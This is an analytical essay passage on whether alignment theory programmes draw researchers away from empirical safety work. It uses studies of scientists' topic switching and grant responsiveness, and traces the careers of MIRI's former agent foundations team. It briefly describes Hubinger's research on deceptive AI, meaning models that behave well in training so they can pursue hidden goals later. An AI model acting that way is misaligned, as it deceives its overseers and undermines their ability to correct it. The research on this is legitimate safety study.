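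The pattern was less consistent among COVID-19 papers, where larger pivots went with lower impact in 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for papers on other subjects. Established expertise may matter less when a problem is new to everyone. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since some fields had as few as 20 COVID-19 papers, and random error in small samples pushes the figure towards 50%.

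Switching to an urgent problem can be the right choice even if a scientist performs worse on it. A virologist's tenth-best idea about COVID-19 may have been worth more in 2020 than their best idea about another virus. Critics can make the same argument about empirical safety work if they can show that it is valuable enough to make up for the theorist's lower output.

#### Young researchers, large teams and grants

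The penalty also appeared among young and old researchers, in small and large teams, and in papers with and without grants. Across all papers from 2010, it was slightly larger for older researchers, rising by about a third with twenty more years of experience. But when each author's papers were compared with that author's other work, among authors who had published five papers in three years, the penalty was largest in the first three years of a career. Neither comparison suggests that a young theorist could change subject without a penalty.

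Other studies of working scientists have found similar results. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in a researcher's specialisation raises citations per paper by about 26%, with a smaller gain for more experienced researchers. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists changed topics less often than their peers in the first 12 years of their careers, and more often after that. This does not show that changing topics made young scientists less productive, because they may have changed when their first topic was going badly.

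Many people who join alignment programmes have no research career to leave, so studies of students may be more relevant to them. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 PhD applications to a large American research university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant applied in a different subject from their last degree. After adjustment for grades and other differences, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Among students who enrolled, the rate of graduating at any given time was about 11% lower for someone who had made the average change. But the study found no significant difference in how many papers the students published or how often they were cited.

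Admissions committees may have rejected the applicants who would have struggled most, so the study probably understates what an average applicant would lose by changing subject. This matters less for estimating r, because safety teams also choose their recruits. Anyone who could not get an empirical job has a d of 0, whatever their r. For young people whom a safety team would hire, the results suggest a slow start but not necessarily worse research.

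### What the pivot penalty implies for alignment

We can use these figures to make a rough guess at r. Hill and colleagues found that researchers who moved into a new broad field, such as from mathematics to computing, were 40% less likely to write a hit. That figure partly reflects differences between researchers. If we reduce it by the same proportion as the penalty shrank when comparing papers by the same person, the loss is 22% to 27%, or about a quarter.

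A theorist who was as good at theory as a typical hire is at experiments would then have an r of about 0.75, and one who was twice as good would have an r of 1.5. A penalty of this size therefore does not show that strong theorists would be bad experimenters. For someone with an outstanding record, the loss would have to be much larger to bring r down to 0.5. Such losses may well happen, because the average includes many scientists who kept using familiar methods in their new field, while a logician moving to language models would have to learn most of the methods from scratch.

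The calculation also uses citations as a measure of value. A safety test that leads a company to delay a dangerous model could be extremely valuable and get few citations, while a paper can attract many citations without making any AI system safer. Newcomers may also get fewer citations because they are unknown in the field, even if their work is good.

The study is also limited because it follows papers rather than careers. Three years after a successful move, a researcher's new papers resemble their recent work and so count as small pivots. If those papers do well, they make the penalty look larger, even though they are evidence that the researcher adapted. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty when they compared each paper with everything its author had written before, but this comparison doesn't show how long recovery takes. Recovery time matters because a theorist who needed two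 years to become a good experimenter might be an excellent choice for a twenty-year career, even if they were a poor choice for an urgent project.

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports an independent evaluator's concerns about an earlier version of the study. The evaluator praised the breadth of the data but thought the researchers had explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, and thought that changes in the timing of rewards or in what journals prefer to publish might explain some of the results.

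The final study addresses some of these concerns. The penalty was similar whether the researchers counted citations over two, five or ten years, and it remained when they classified references by field. The concern about benefits is harder to dismiss, because papers with large pivots tended to combine ideas in ways that were new to science as a whole, and citations may not capture the full benefit of such combinations. Journal preferences matter most for the COVID-19 result, because it depends on where papers appeared.

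The measure may also work less well in machine learning. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and citation databases often treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal. A researcher who starts citing a newer edition of the same conference can therefore appear to have changed subject. Ten of the 153 fields in the study showed no penalty, and the three largest of those were small branches of computer science. The larger branches did show a penalty, but a researcher's measured pivot there may not reflect how much they had to learn.

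Alignment is also much younger than most of the fields in the study, so a newcomer to empirical safety work has fewer years of earlier research to catch up on than a newcomer to organic chemistry. This supports the critics' view that theorists could switch, but only for the part of the work that is new. Machine-learning engineering is not new, and a theorist would compete with people who have done it for years.

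How much researchers would have to learn to do empirical work also varies among speculative programmes. Researchers at Timaeus already study the training of real networks, so they might need to learn little to move to another branch of interpretability. Someone who works on decision theory would need to learn much more. An average for "theorists" would hide this difference, and nobody appears to have measured how much either group would need to learn.

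Newcomers to a speculative programme may face a pivot penalty too. Suppose a physicist is choosing between agent foundations and empirical safety, and would lose a quarter of their usual effectiveness in either. The penalty lowers r and S, the value of their speculative work, by the same proportion, so if S was greater than the loss to empirical work before the adjustment, it still is afterwards. The penalty affects the comparison only when one field is further than the other from the physicist's previous work.

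The penalty for changing fields is therefore a better reason to leave an established theorist in place than to recruit a new one. Someone with ten years in agent foundations would face it only if they left. For a neuroscientist, brain-like AGI safety may be a smaller change than testing language models, and an expert in software proofs may have little to learn before joining a formal-verification programme. A string theorist entering agent foundations has no such advantage, unless general mathematical ability makes up for inexperience in the field.

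### Whether brilliance transfers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that talent in other fields usually carries over to alignment. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a funder who paid eminent scientists $5 million each to enter alignment should not expect great work. He says many of them became eminent in fields where it is easy to tell quickly whether a result is good. They might do much worse without that feedback, and probably would not know which parts of alignment are difficult. He also thinks few people can notice those difficulties unprompted, and he does not know how to teach this skill.

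Yudkowsky makes an exception for very talented people who are interested in the problem and have done the reading, especially if they are in their twenties, though he claims only that they are more likely than a random person to make an important contribution. He does not dismiss training in physics either. He imagines a world that handled the danger well, where half the people who would have gone into string theory worked on alignment instead and made real progress.

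Yudkowsky's argument is about people moving into foundational alignment research, where feedback is slow and experts disagree about what counts as progress. It counts against speculative programmes that hope to succeed by hiring famous outsiders. It is less relevant to whether a theorist could do experiments, since an experimenter often finds out within days that an idea does not work. A theorist might even do better with faster feedback. But Yudkowsky does not compare people who made either move, and he thinks the existing field is too unproductive for success within it to prove much.

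John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, is more optimistic about recruits from physics. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argues that most safety researchers choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He says newcomers who try a hard problem make no progress and leave, while those who pick an easier one soon have results and keep getting grants. Others give up on the hard problem within seconds because they can't see where to start.

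Wentworth writes that physicists who understand the hard problems tend to see ways to begin. He wants to recruit people at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc", though he cares about their ability and knowledge rather than the qualification, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He thinks a doctorate in machine learning does not usually provide the same general technical skill. He has tried to train less experienced people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

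Wentworth's evidence is his own experience, including the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Attendees had already chosen the subject, and many people who found nothing to work on had presumably left it, so the group can't be used to judge how an average physicist would do. Someone who sees a way to start on a problem also may not solve it, and Wentworth's critics would dispute his judgement of which problems matter.

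If Wentworth is right that physics gives people unusually general technical skills, those skills might also help them do experiments. That would raise r and make each recruit a larger loss to empirical work. Wentworth could accept this and still argue that they should do theory because their advantage is greatest there and much empirical work has little value. His case would then depend on a high S and a low E, and he wouldn't need to claim that physicists would be bad at experiments.

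Wentworth also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they encourage each other to keep working on hard problems. Such a community might protect unusual ideas, but it would also give its members fewer chances to learn from experimenters or earn the endorsements that safety teams rely on when hiring. A physicist who later wanted to leave theory could therefore find it harder than when they joined.

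## Whether researchers would be willing to switch

A theorist who would make a good experimenter may still turn down an empirical job. She may find language models dull, or think of herself as a mathematician and not want to become an engineer. Her collaborators may all work on theory. The job may be in San Francisco while her family lives in Prague. Or she may believe that experiments on today's models won't help anyone control much more capable ones. Any of these reasons lowers d, the chance that she would otherwise have done empirical work.

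An employer can often overcome a researcher's dislike of the subject or the city with better pay, a more interesting project or remote work. But someone who went into theory to reduce the danger from AI, and who judges the experiments useless, needs an argument or new evidence to change her mind. Wentworth makes this kind of judgement when he complains that most safety researchers choose problems because they are easy.

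It can be hard to tell whether a theorist refuses to switch because she dislikes empirical work or because she thinks it matters less, since people who hate debugging code have a motive to believe that debugging doesn't matter. But critics need to know which reason they are dealing with. If she just dislikes the work, a better offer could win her over. If she is wrong about its value, critics would have to persuade her, and closing her programme wouldn't do that. If she is right, a year of empirical work is worth less than critics think, and little is lost if she refuses.

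In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks from advanced AI. Shermohammed, who helped to analyse the interviews, reports that 51% said five or six months later that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Far fewer wanted to change jobs, although as machine-learning researchers they already had most of the skills for empirical safety work. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those wanted to learn more first, or needed a more specific research question or some incentive. Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments, so the interested share of all 97 was probably lower.

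### The price of a new topic

The most detailed measurement of scientists' reluctance to change topic comes from American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants propose whatever they like, but it also issues calls for proposals on narrow subjects, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each. Scientists who work on something else have to decide whether the money is worth changing topic for. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these decisions to estimate how much money would make up for a given change of topic.

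He compared each scientist's earlier publications with the objectives of each call, using an algorithm designed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of medical papers. The similarity of documents a and b is

Σⱼ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

where w(j, a) is the weight of topic j in document a. The weight rises with the number of times the topic comes up in the document and falls with the square root of how common it is everywhere. If two documents share a topic that appears in one paper in 10,000, it therefore adds 100 times as much to their similarity as an equally prominent topic that appears in one paper in 100.

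The data cover 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in about one pairing in 1,800. Large sums attract rivals, which can put applicants off, so Myers estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect. This correction nearly doubled the estimated effect of money, but a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity still raised the chance of an application three to six times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

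Myers concluded that scientists would value a project one standard deviation closer to their earlier work as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding. One standard deviation is a small change. He gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Staying with the same species, a close next project would be a dengue vaccine, and an average one would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The team would need about four times the funding to prefer the average project to the close one.

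Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, which means that a 10% increase in expected funding produces a 1% change in similarity. The commonly cited dollar figures predate the paper's publication. A draft abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a one-standard-deviation change at an extra $1 million a year. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers's 2019 article for a general audience, estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million in return for a 30% change, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants.

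These figures are for grants, not salaries. A grant pays for staff and equipment, and a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A decision theorist has no laboratory to refit, so most of that equipment cost would not apply. But moving from decision theory to testing language models is a much bigger change than moving from one monkey vaccine to another, so Myers's estimates can't be applied to it.

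The choice of topics may also have affected the result. NIH staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill gats where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may therefore have wanted extra money because a topic was unattractive, not only because it was unfamiliar. If so, the estimated cost of switching is too high. Requests from Congress could bias the estimate downward, since lobbying tends to favour diseases with good scientific opportunities. Empirical safety work is already the most popular kind of alignment research, so a call for it might need to offer less.

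#### What the scientists produced, and for how long

To measure the effects of the targeted grants, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. In the fullest version of the published analysis, winning either a targeted or an open grant raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by about 7%.

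The people who applied for targeted grants were also productive. Before applying, they and the applicants for open grants had published about 17 papers per person as first or last author. Afterwards, the targeted applicants published an average of 10.3 papers and the open applicants 9.0, including those who didn't win a grant. Myers concluded that this productivity may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

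That is less encouraging than it looks for anyone who wants to move theorists into experiments, because the people who answered a call mostly already worked close to its topic. Their productivity shows that a funder can attract good scientists from related topics, but it is little evidence of how scientists from distant topics would do, and the pivot penalty gives some reason for pessimism.

Myers has given different answers on whether the changes lasted. In his 2019 article, he wrote that the extra output and the shift in topic faded after four to five years, and that a persistent change might need much larger sums. In his 2024 slides, he answered "yes" to the question of whether redirections are persistent. The published charts stop five years after the award decision, so they can't show whether anyone changed subject permanently.

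The scientists in Myers's study could also apply for an open grant instead of responding to a call. A theorist whose programme has closed can't carry on as before, so she might accept a change she would have refused while it was running. But empirical safety is only one of her options. A logician may find that a university mathematics department is much closer to her earlier work than an AI company is. The careers of former MIRI staff are a better guide to such choices than any study of medical grants.

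### What scientists will give up in pay

Myers's estimate combines dislike of a new topic with the practical difficulty of learning it. Economists have tried to isolate preferences by looking at salaries. If scientists enjoy research, they should accept lower pay for a job that lets them do more of it. But the best scientists tend to get both the highest salaries and the jobs with the most research, which can hide the pay they give up.

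Suppose one biologist has two offers from companies, $150,000 for a job with no research of her own and $120,000 for one that lets her pursue and publish it. She would give up $30,000 a year to do research. A less able biologist has a single offer of $90,000, without research. The average offer is then $120,000 for both kinds of job, so research appears to cost nothing when only the averages are compared.

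Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, solved this problem by collecting data on biologists who had received several job offers as they finished their postdoctoral work. He compared each person's offers and found that the more scientific jobs paid less. The result held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person.

In Stern's model, the salary in an offer is

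γ + γ(φβ − α) × science

Here γ is the scientist's ability, and "science" is 1 for a research-oriented job and 0 for any other. α is the strength of the scientist's taste for research, β is the employer's revenue from research, and φ is the share of the gains that goes to the scientist. Research jobs pay less if α is greater than φβ.

The discount understates the taste for research, because employers who profit from research pass some of the gain on to researchers in their pay. If α is 0.3 and φβ is 0.1, the abler biologist gives up 20% of her salary to do research (the $30,000 in the example), but she would have been willing to give up 30%, or $45,000. A discount can also have causes other than taste. For example, a young scientist may accept lower pay now because publications will help her get a better job later.

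Nobody appears to have made the same comparison in alignment, which would require researchers with offers from both a theoretical group and an experimental team. AI companies usually pay far more than small non-profits, so a theorist who turned down a company's offer to stay in agent foundations has shown either a strong taste for the subject or a strong belief in it. Theorists who never had such an offer haven't shown this. The comparison would also differ from Stern's, because his biologists were choosing how much research to do, while alignment researchers would be choosing what to research.

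People do not always follow a strong career preference. Sauermann and Roach (2012), in *Science PhD Career Preferences*, note that people often regard academic research as the preferred career for science PhDs, but most American graduates go into industry, government or other work. Many scientists evidently take another job when the one they want is scarce. If agent foundations had no paid positions, some of the people who now prefer it might likewise take jobs in interpretability.

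### Why a grant may buy more of the same

The design of a research grant may affect who seeks it more than it affects the research strategy of those who receive it. Myers and Tham (2023) concluded this after asking professors at major American research universities how they would respond to grants of different sizes and lengths. In slides for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, they reported that larger grants led professors to expand existing projects, while smaller ones led them to start new projects. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks.

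The professors were answering hypothetical questions. If they would behave as they predicted, a large unrestricted grant to a theorist would probably produce more theory. A small grant for one experiment might do more to change her direction. Myers noted in 2019 that he knew of no grant that paid scientists simply to change their laboratory's focus, since funders almost always expect the money to produce research. A theorist who needs a year to learn machine-learning engineering faces the same problem if her funder expects papers from that year.

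Researchers do change course without being paid to. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* describes interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, who commonly departed from their plans between winning a grant and publishing the results. They gave chance discoveries, failures and curiosity as reasons. These changes started from work they were already doing, and most were probably much smaller than a move from logic to language models.

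In wartime, scientists have sometimes chosen problems because they were important rather than because they were interesting. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard worked on the atomic bomb because they understood what was at stake. But the problem was in their own field, and the government soon provided colleagues, money and a clear goal. The theorists whom critics want to move to empirical safety work would have to go further from their own subject.

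### Established researchers

The difficulty of switching to empirical work supports the defenders of speculative programmes. If, say, a fifth of the speculative researchers in McAleese's count took empirical jobs after their programmes closed, the rest of the field would gain only four or five people.

Studies of scientific careers generally support a low figure. Martialay, in *Advancing the Science of Science*, describes an analysis in which few scientists moved away from their original focus. Those who did moved gradually, and their new interests tended to include favourite topics from earlier in their careers. A theorist following this pattern might go from agent foundations to the mathematics of learning, and only later to experiments on real networks.

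Seniority does not always make people less flexible. Kelchtermans, Neicu and Veugelers (2022), in *Off the Beaten Path*, followed 734 researchers in biomedicine, science and engineering at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, from 1992 to 2001. Each step up the academic ranks made a researcher more likely to enter a new field, perhaps because failing was less risky for those with secure jobs. Among researchers who entered new fields, higher rank did not lead to more distant moves, but those with the strongest work were more likely to move to distant fields. Funding did not make researchers more likely to enter a new field, although tentative results suggested that those with grants moved further when they did.

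A professor who enters a second field can keep working in the first, so these results are not evidence that senior researchers would give up their old subject. They do suggest that job security matters. Theorists at small non-profits rarely have anything like tenure, so a critic who wants some of them to try experiments could offer a secure position that lets them return to theory if the experiments go badly.

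### Students and other newcomers

The argument about switching costs is much weaker for people who have not specialised. A student with a year of mathematics and a year of programming may be almost equally happy to study decision theory or interpretability. A good supervisor or her first fellowship offer could decide which she chooses. If she later becomes as reluctant to switch as Myers's scientists, that choice may determine what she works on for decades.

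Suppose a speculative programme recruits ten students, five of whom would otherwise have become experimenters. Ten years later, perhaps only one of the ten would take an empirical job if the programme closed. Asking them then what they would do would give an estimate of 0.1 for d, although it was 0.5 when they were recruited. So the programme could still take new students away from empirical work even if few of its present staff would switch.

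Some students change their career preferences. A study of doctoral students at 39 American universities, reported by Inside Higher Ed, tracked their interest in an academic career during their training. About three in ten changed their minds, with 25% losing all interest and 5% becoming more interested. Interest stayed high for 55%, and the other 15% had never had any. Those who changed their minds were reconsidering an academic career rather than their subject, but Xiang and colleagues' admissions data show that many young people are willing to change subject too.

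Some newcomers have already made up their minds. Someone with a doctorate in logic has spent years doing abstract work by choice, and may be closer to an established theorist than to an undergraduate in their willingness to switch. The theory track at MATS looks for "serious mathematical maturity" and people who can work without much direction. MATS says the track is based on the assumption that scaling up current empirical techniques will not solve some of the hardest problems in alignment. The track is therefore likely to attract people who would turn down experimental work because they doubt it would solve those problems, as well as because they prefer theory.

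There is little direct evidence on how newcomers choose an agenda. Applicants for MATS's summer 2024 programme preferred research on understanding existing models, such as interpretability and testing, to research on controlling AI systems, and ranked theory below both. Fellows already in the programme generally wanted to continue with the agenda they had started. The reason may be selection more than habit, since they had gone through a demanding application process to work on it.

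Some researchers switch early on. Jesse Hoogland, who now runs Timaeus, joined MATS to work on deceptive AI with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. According to MATS, he became interested during the programme in how AI systems develop as they are trained. He then helped organise two conferences from which Timaeus's research agenda grew. His group runs experiments on real networks, so empirical work may have lost very little even if, as a critic might argue, a speculative agenda drew him away from more conventional safety research.

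MATS's application form could provide better evidence. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* explains that they first chose which research tracks interested them, including Empirical and Theory. An applicant who chose only Theory probably has a low d. One who chose both is the kind of recruit critics worry about, particularly if they were good enough for either track and went into theory because a theorist made them an offer. Following the applicants whom the theory mentors narrowly rejected would show how many went on to do experiments and how many gave up on alignment.

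## What alignment theorists did when their programmes closed

At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team. Several established theorists lost their jobs while safety teams elsewhere wanted to hire experienced researchers. If theoretical programmes keep people out of empirical work, we would expect some of these theorists to have moved into it.

### Why MIRI closed the team

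MIRI made agent foundations its main work in 2013. In 2017 it turned to a second programme that involved much more engineering. By the end of 2020, its executive director, Nate Soares, judged that this second programme had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). The institute spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that the agent foundations team stayed the same size during those years and that nobody tried to expand it.

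By then MIRI's leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. They had become slightly more hopeful about governments, because the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger. They therefore put policy and communications ahead of research, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

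Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored MIRI's agent foundations team. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, both had become more pessimistic that the team's work would produce significant results in time. Senior staff considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it become an independent group raising its own money under MIRI's charitable status, but decided to part ways with the team.

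Lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). It also expected spending to rise from $5.6 million in 2024 to $6.5–7 million in 2025, because it was hiring for communications and governance. Any money saved on theory went to those teams rather than to experiments.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, had proposed something closer to what critics of speculative work want. In a dissenting note to the strategy update, she argued that MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term was research, and that it should employ more empirical researchers. She also wanted MIRI to keep using its experience in agent foundations to help design safety standards.

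### What the members did next

MIRI named only Scott Garrabrant in its announcement. He has a doctorate in mathematics and is the main author of a well-known method for assigning probabilities to logical statements. Abram Demski, his long-standing collaborator, also lost his job. Sam Eisenstat, a third member, had studied mathematical logic but also had experience of machine learning. According to an older MIRI staff page, he worked at Google on the automatic construction of deep-learning models before he joined.

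MIRI expected the team to continue as independent researchers. Demski described his position about a month later in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024). He had applied for grants and looked for jobs, but had found neither. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research rather than pivot, so he mainly expected to stay in agent foundations. His main subject was the "tiling agents" problem of when an AI system that can modify itself would preserve the properties that make it safe. He was also interested in using current AI systems to speed up safety research.

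The advice Demski received came from people who knew his work, so it is slight evidence about comparative advantage, though it may also reflect whom he asked. He did not say what kinds of job he had looked for, so he might have accepted an empirical one if offered it. It was a bad time to look for one, because OpenAI had recently disbanded its team for aligning superhuman AI. Anyone from that team looking for work would have been a stronger candidate for most experimental jobs.

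MIRI's secrecy may also have made it harder for its researchers to move. For years the institute kept much of its research private in case it helped others build more powerful AI. Demski wrote that the secrecy had left him somewhat burned out, and he thought it slowed research because outsiders could not comment. Outsiders also could not recommend researchers for work they had not seen, and safety teams rely heavily on recommendations.

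Demski asked readers to support him through Patreon, a website for monthly donations. One commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then offered to make a salary. That level seems to have been $50 a month, so 200 supporters would have brought in $120,000 a year.

Larger sums came from the investor Jaan Tallinn, through a fund that recommends grants for him to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) included $103,000 for Eisenstat's research, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) included $593,000 for what had become the Eisenstat Research Program. Both times, MIRI agreed to receive part of the money on his behalf, although it had decided against a similar arrangement for the whole team. The 2025 recommendations also included $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field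 Network (AFFINE), which was trying to give researchers like these a new home.

Demski taught at an AFFINE seminar in the Czech Republic. According to Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, it had thirty fellows, and Richard Ngo was also a mentor. The closure did take some research time away from agent foundations. Demski, for example, spent much of the first half of 2024 on discussions about the team's future and then on grant and job applications. But none of the three appears to have spent the next two years on experiments.

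### The new team at Resolution

In 2026 Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant reunited at Resolution, a large new non-profit founded by researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus. Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni joined them. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team. Their first projects are about how minds form concepts, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory.

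Gillen wants researchers to be motivated by curiosity as well as by the danger from AI. The questions overlap with old ones in philosophy, economics and mathematics, and Gillen thinks that researchers who are not curious about them easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. A critic could reply that people always find good reasons to work on what they enjoy, but Gillen could still be right, since it is hard to work for years on a problem without visible progress unless you take some pleasure in it. Either way, a team that selects for curiosity about the foundations of game theory will tend to select people with a low *d*.

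Gillen also concedes that the team's research, like most AI safety research, will probably be of little use if somebody develops superintelligence soon. Gillen generally ranks efforts to delay or stop the race towards it above any technical research. This supports the critics' view that agent foundations has little value if time is short, but Gillen applies the same judgement to most empirical work. Somebody with these views who gives up on theory has more reason to campaign for a halt to AI development than to test language models.

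The move may still bring the theorists closer to experiments. They joined partly to find out whether AI could speed up their research, though Gillen is unsure how much it will help. Resolution plans to combine theory with experiments, and expects that some deep ideas from agent foundations can be applied to existing language models. If that happens, empirical work will gain something from people who never agreed to switch to it. But it may not, because each research director will have substantial freedom over what their group studies.

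Theorists also no longer have to accept low pay to work on their subject. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay well above what universities and non-profits normally offer, though below the value of shares in a leading AI company.

### Theorists who moved to other work

Evan Hubinger is the best-known example of a theorist who moved to empirical work, a move that critics would welcome. In 2019 he worked on the theory of how training might produce an AI system with its own goals, and how such a system could behave well during training so that it could pursue those goals later. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists him among the institute's researchers. He now does empirical work at Anthropic. According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, he has followed his theory of deceptive AI with demonstrations in real models.

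Hubinger's case shows that someone can do influential theoretical work at MIRI and then become an experimenter. Gillen counts the 2019 research as part of the tradition that Resolution's team wants to continue, so it was not marginal theory. But Hubinger kept working on much the same question with different methods. A researcher can test a theory about deceptive language models on language models, whereas it is much less obvious what experiment Garrabrant would run on the probabilities of logical statements. Hubinger's time as a theorist may also have made his experiments better, in which case his years at MIRI partly helped empirical work.

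Tsvi Benson-Tilsen left alignment theory for human genetic engineering. He had taken leave from a doctoral programme in logic at Berkeley to work on the foundations of rational agency at MIRI, according to The Org's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. After seven years he concluded that neither he nor anyone else alive was clever enough to solve alignment, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports. He co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic engineering of human embryos, sperm and eggs so that a future generation might be intelligent enough to solve it.

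In a 2025 appeal for donations on Manifund, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that he had studied the field for three years and was living on his savings, so his interest began about two years before MIRI closed the team. Soares and Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion about human ability, and Hänni wrote a supportive comment on the appeal before he joined Resolution. Empirical alignment research is not the obvious second choice for people with this view, because they expect present-day humans to fail at it too.

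Others went into government and policy. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI's alignment team to do theory, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky turned to public campaigning. Theory lost some of its most prominent people through these moves, and none of them joined empirical teams at AI companies, although Christiano's institute does use empirical work to test models.

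Empirical researchers change direction too. Aaron Scher had managed student research teams on interpretability and on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter their users. MIRI hired him for its governance team in July 2024, just after the theorists left. Geoffrey Irving, who helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback and led teams that built early language models at DeepMind, now directs research at Resolution. He had done theoretical work before, and Resolution will run experiments, so the move takes only part of his time away from empirical safety work. But he is the sort of person critics have in mind, because experienced research leaders are hard to replace.

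| Person | Earlier work | Later work | Forced or chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Agent foundations at MIRI | Independent research, then agent foundations at Resolution | Forced out of MIRI, chose to stay in theory |
| Abram Demski | Agent foundations at MIRI | Independent research and teaching, then agent foundations at Resolution | Forced out of MIRI, chose to stay in theory |
| Sam Eisenstat | Deep learning at Google, then agent foundations at MIRI | Own research programme, then agent foundations at Resolution | Forced out of MIRI, chose to stay in theory |
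| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Agent foundations at MIRI | Human intelligence enhancement | Chosen |
| Evan Hubinger | Theory of deceptive AI, including at MIRI | Experiments at Anthropic | Probably chosen |
| Paul Christiano | Empirical work at OpenAI, then theory | US AI Safety Institute | Chosen |
| Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky | Alignment theory at MIRI | Policy and public campaigning | Chosen |
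| Aaron Scher | Interpretability and sycophancy projects | AI governance at MIRI | Chosen |
| Geoffrey Irving | Language models and training methods | Theory and experiments at UK AISI and Resolution | Chosen |

### How much the cases say about diversion

A programme's diversion share is the fraction of its recruits who would otherwise have done empirical safety work. None of the three theorists who lost their jobs at MIRI and later joined Resolution moved to empirical work. If each had a 50% chance of moving, the probability that all three would stay in theory would be 12.5%. If each had a 20% chance, it would be 51%. The outcome is therefore about four times as likely with a diversion share of 20% as with one of 50%, but it hardly helps distinguish 20% from 10%.

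Even that overstates the evidence, because it treats the three as independent. They had worked together for years, and each had more reason to stay in theory if the others did. They are also easy to trace because they stayed, whereas a less prominent colleague who took an engineering job in 2024 would not appear in an announcement about agent foundations.

The people still on the team in 2024 were also unlikely ever to leave theory. Anyone who preferred experiments could have left earlier, as Hubinger did. MIRI did not try to expand the team in 2021 and 2022, so it probably had few recent recruits who were still undecided. MIRI had also often advised prospective researchers and engineers who did not fit its unusual work to apply to Redwood Research, which runs safety experiments. This is some evidence for the defenders, since a theoretical programme that sends good experimenters elsewhere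 takes fewer of them away from empirical work.

The end of MIRI's 2017 programme might have been a better test, because it involved more engineering and its staff would have needed less retraining. MIRI's annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, which may mean some of them left. However, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) shows that relocating staff during the pandemic pushed up costs that year. Nobody seems to have published a list of where the programme's engineers went.

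Theorists who lost their jobs in 2024 found other funding for theoretical work. Their choices are good evidence of what happens when a funder closes one programme and others stay open, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if every funder stopped paying for agent foundations. Demski was already looking for jobs after a month, and a few years without grants might have persuaded him to take one in empirical safety or to leave alignment.

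The loss to empirical work can also be large when the diversion share is low. Hubinger is one of five researchers in the table who worked on theory at MIRI without running the institute, so counting him as diverted gives a share of one in five. Suppose his experiments are worth those of three typical hires, and the next candidate would make up only a fifth of the loss if he had stayed in theory. Empirical work would then have lost 2.4 years of a typical hire's work for every year he stayed, as much as from the recruitment of 40 of the mathematicians in the earlier example. These values are invented, but the critics' best case may rest on one or two people like him rather than on the average theorist.

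By 2024 the former MIRI researchers had each spent years in theory, so their refusal to leave it then does not show what they would have done if MIRI had never hired them. Eisenstat might have stayed in machine learning. But at Google he could have ended up making AI more powerful instead of safer, so hiring him may not have taken a researcher away from empirical safety work. Gillen's team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later, who may have very different alternatives from the five people who will train them.

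## Whether speculative programmes bring new people into the field

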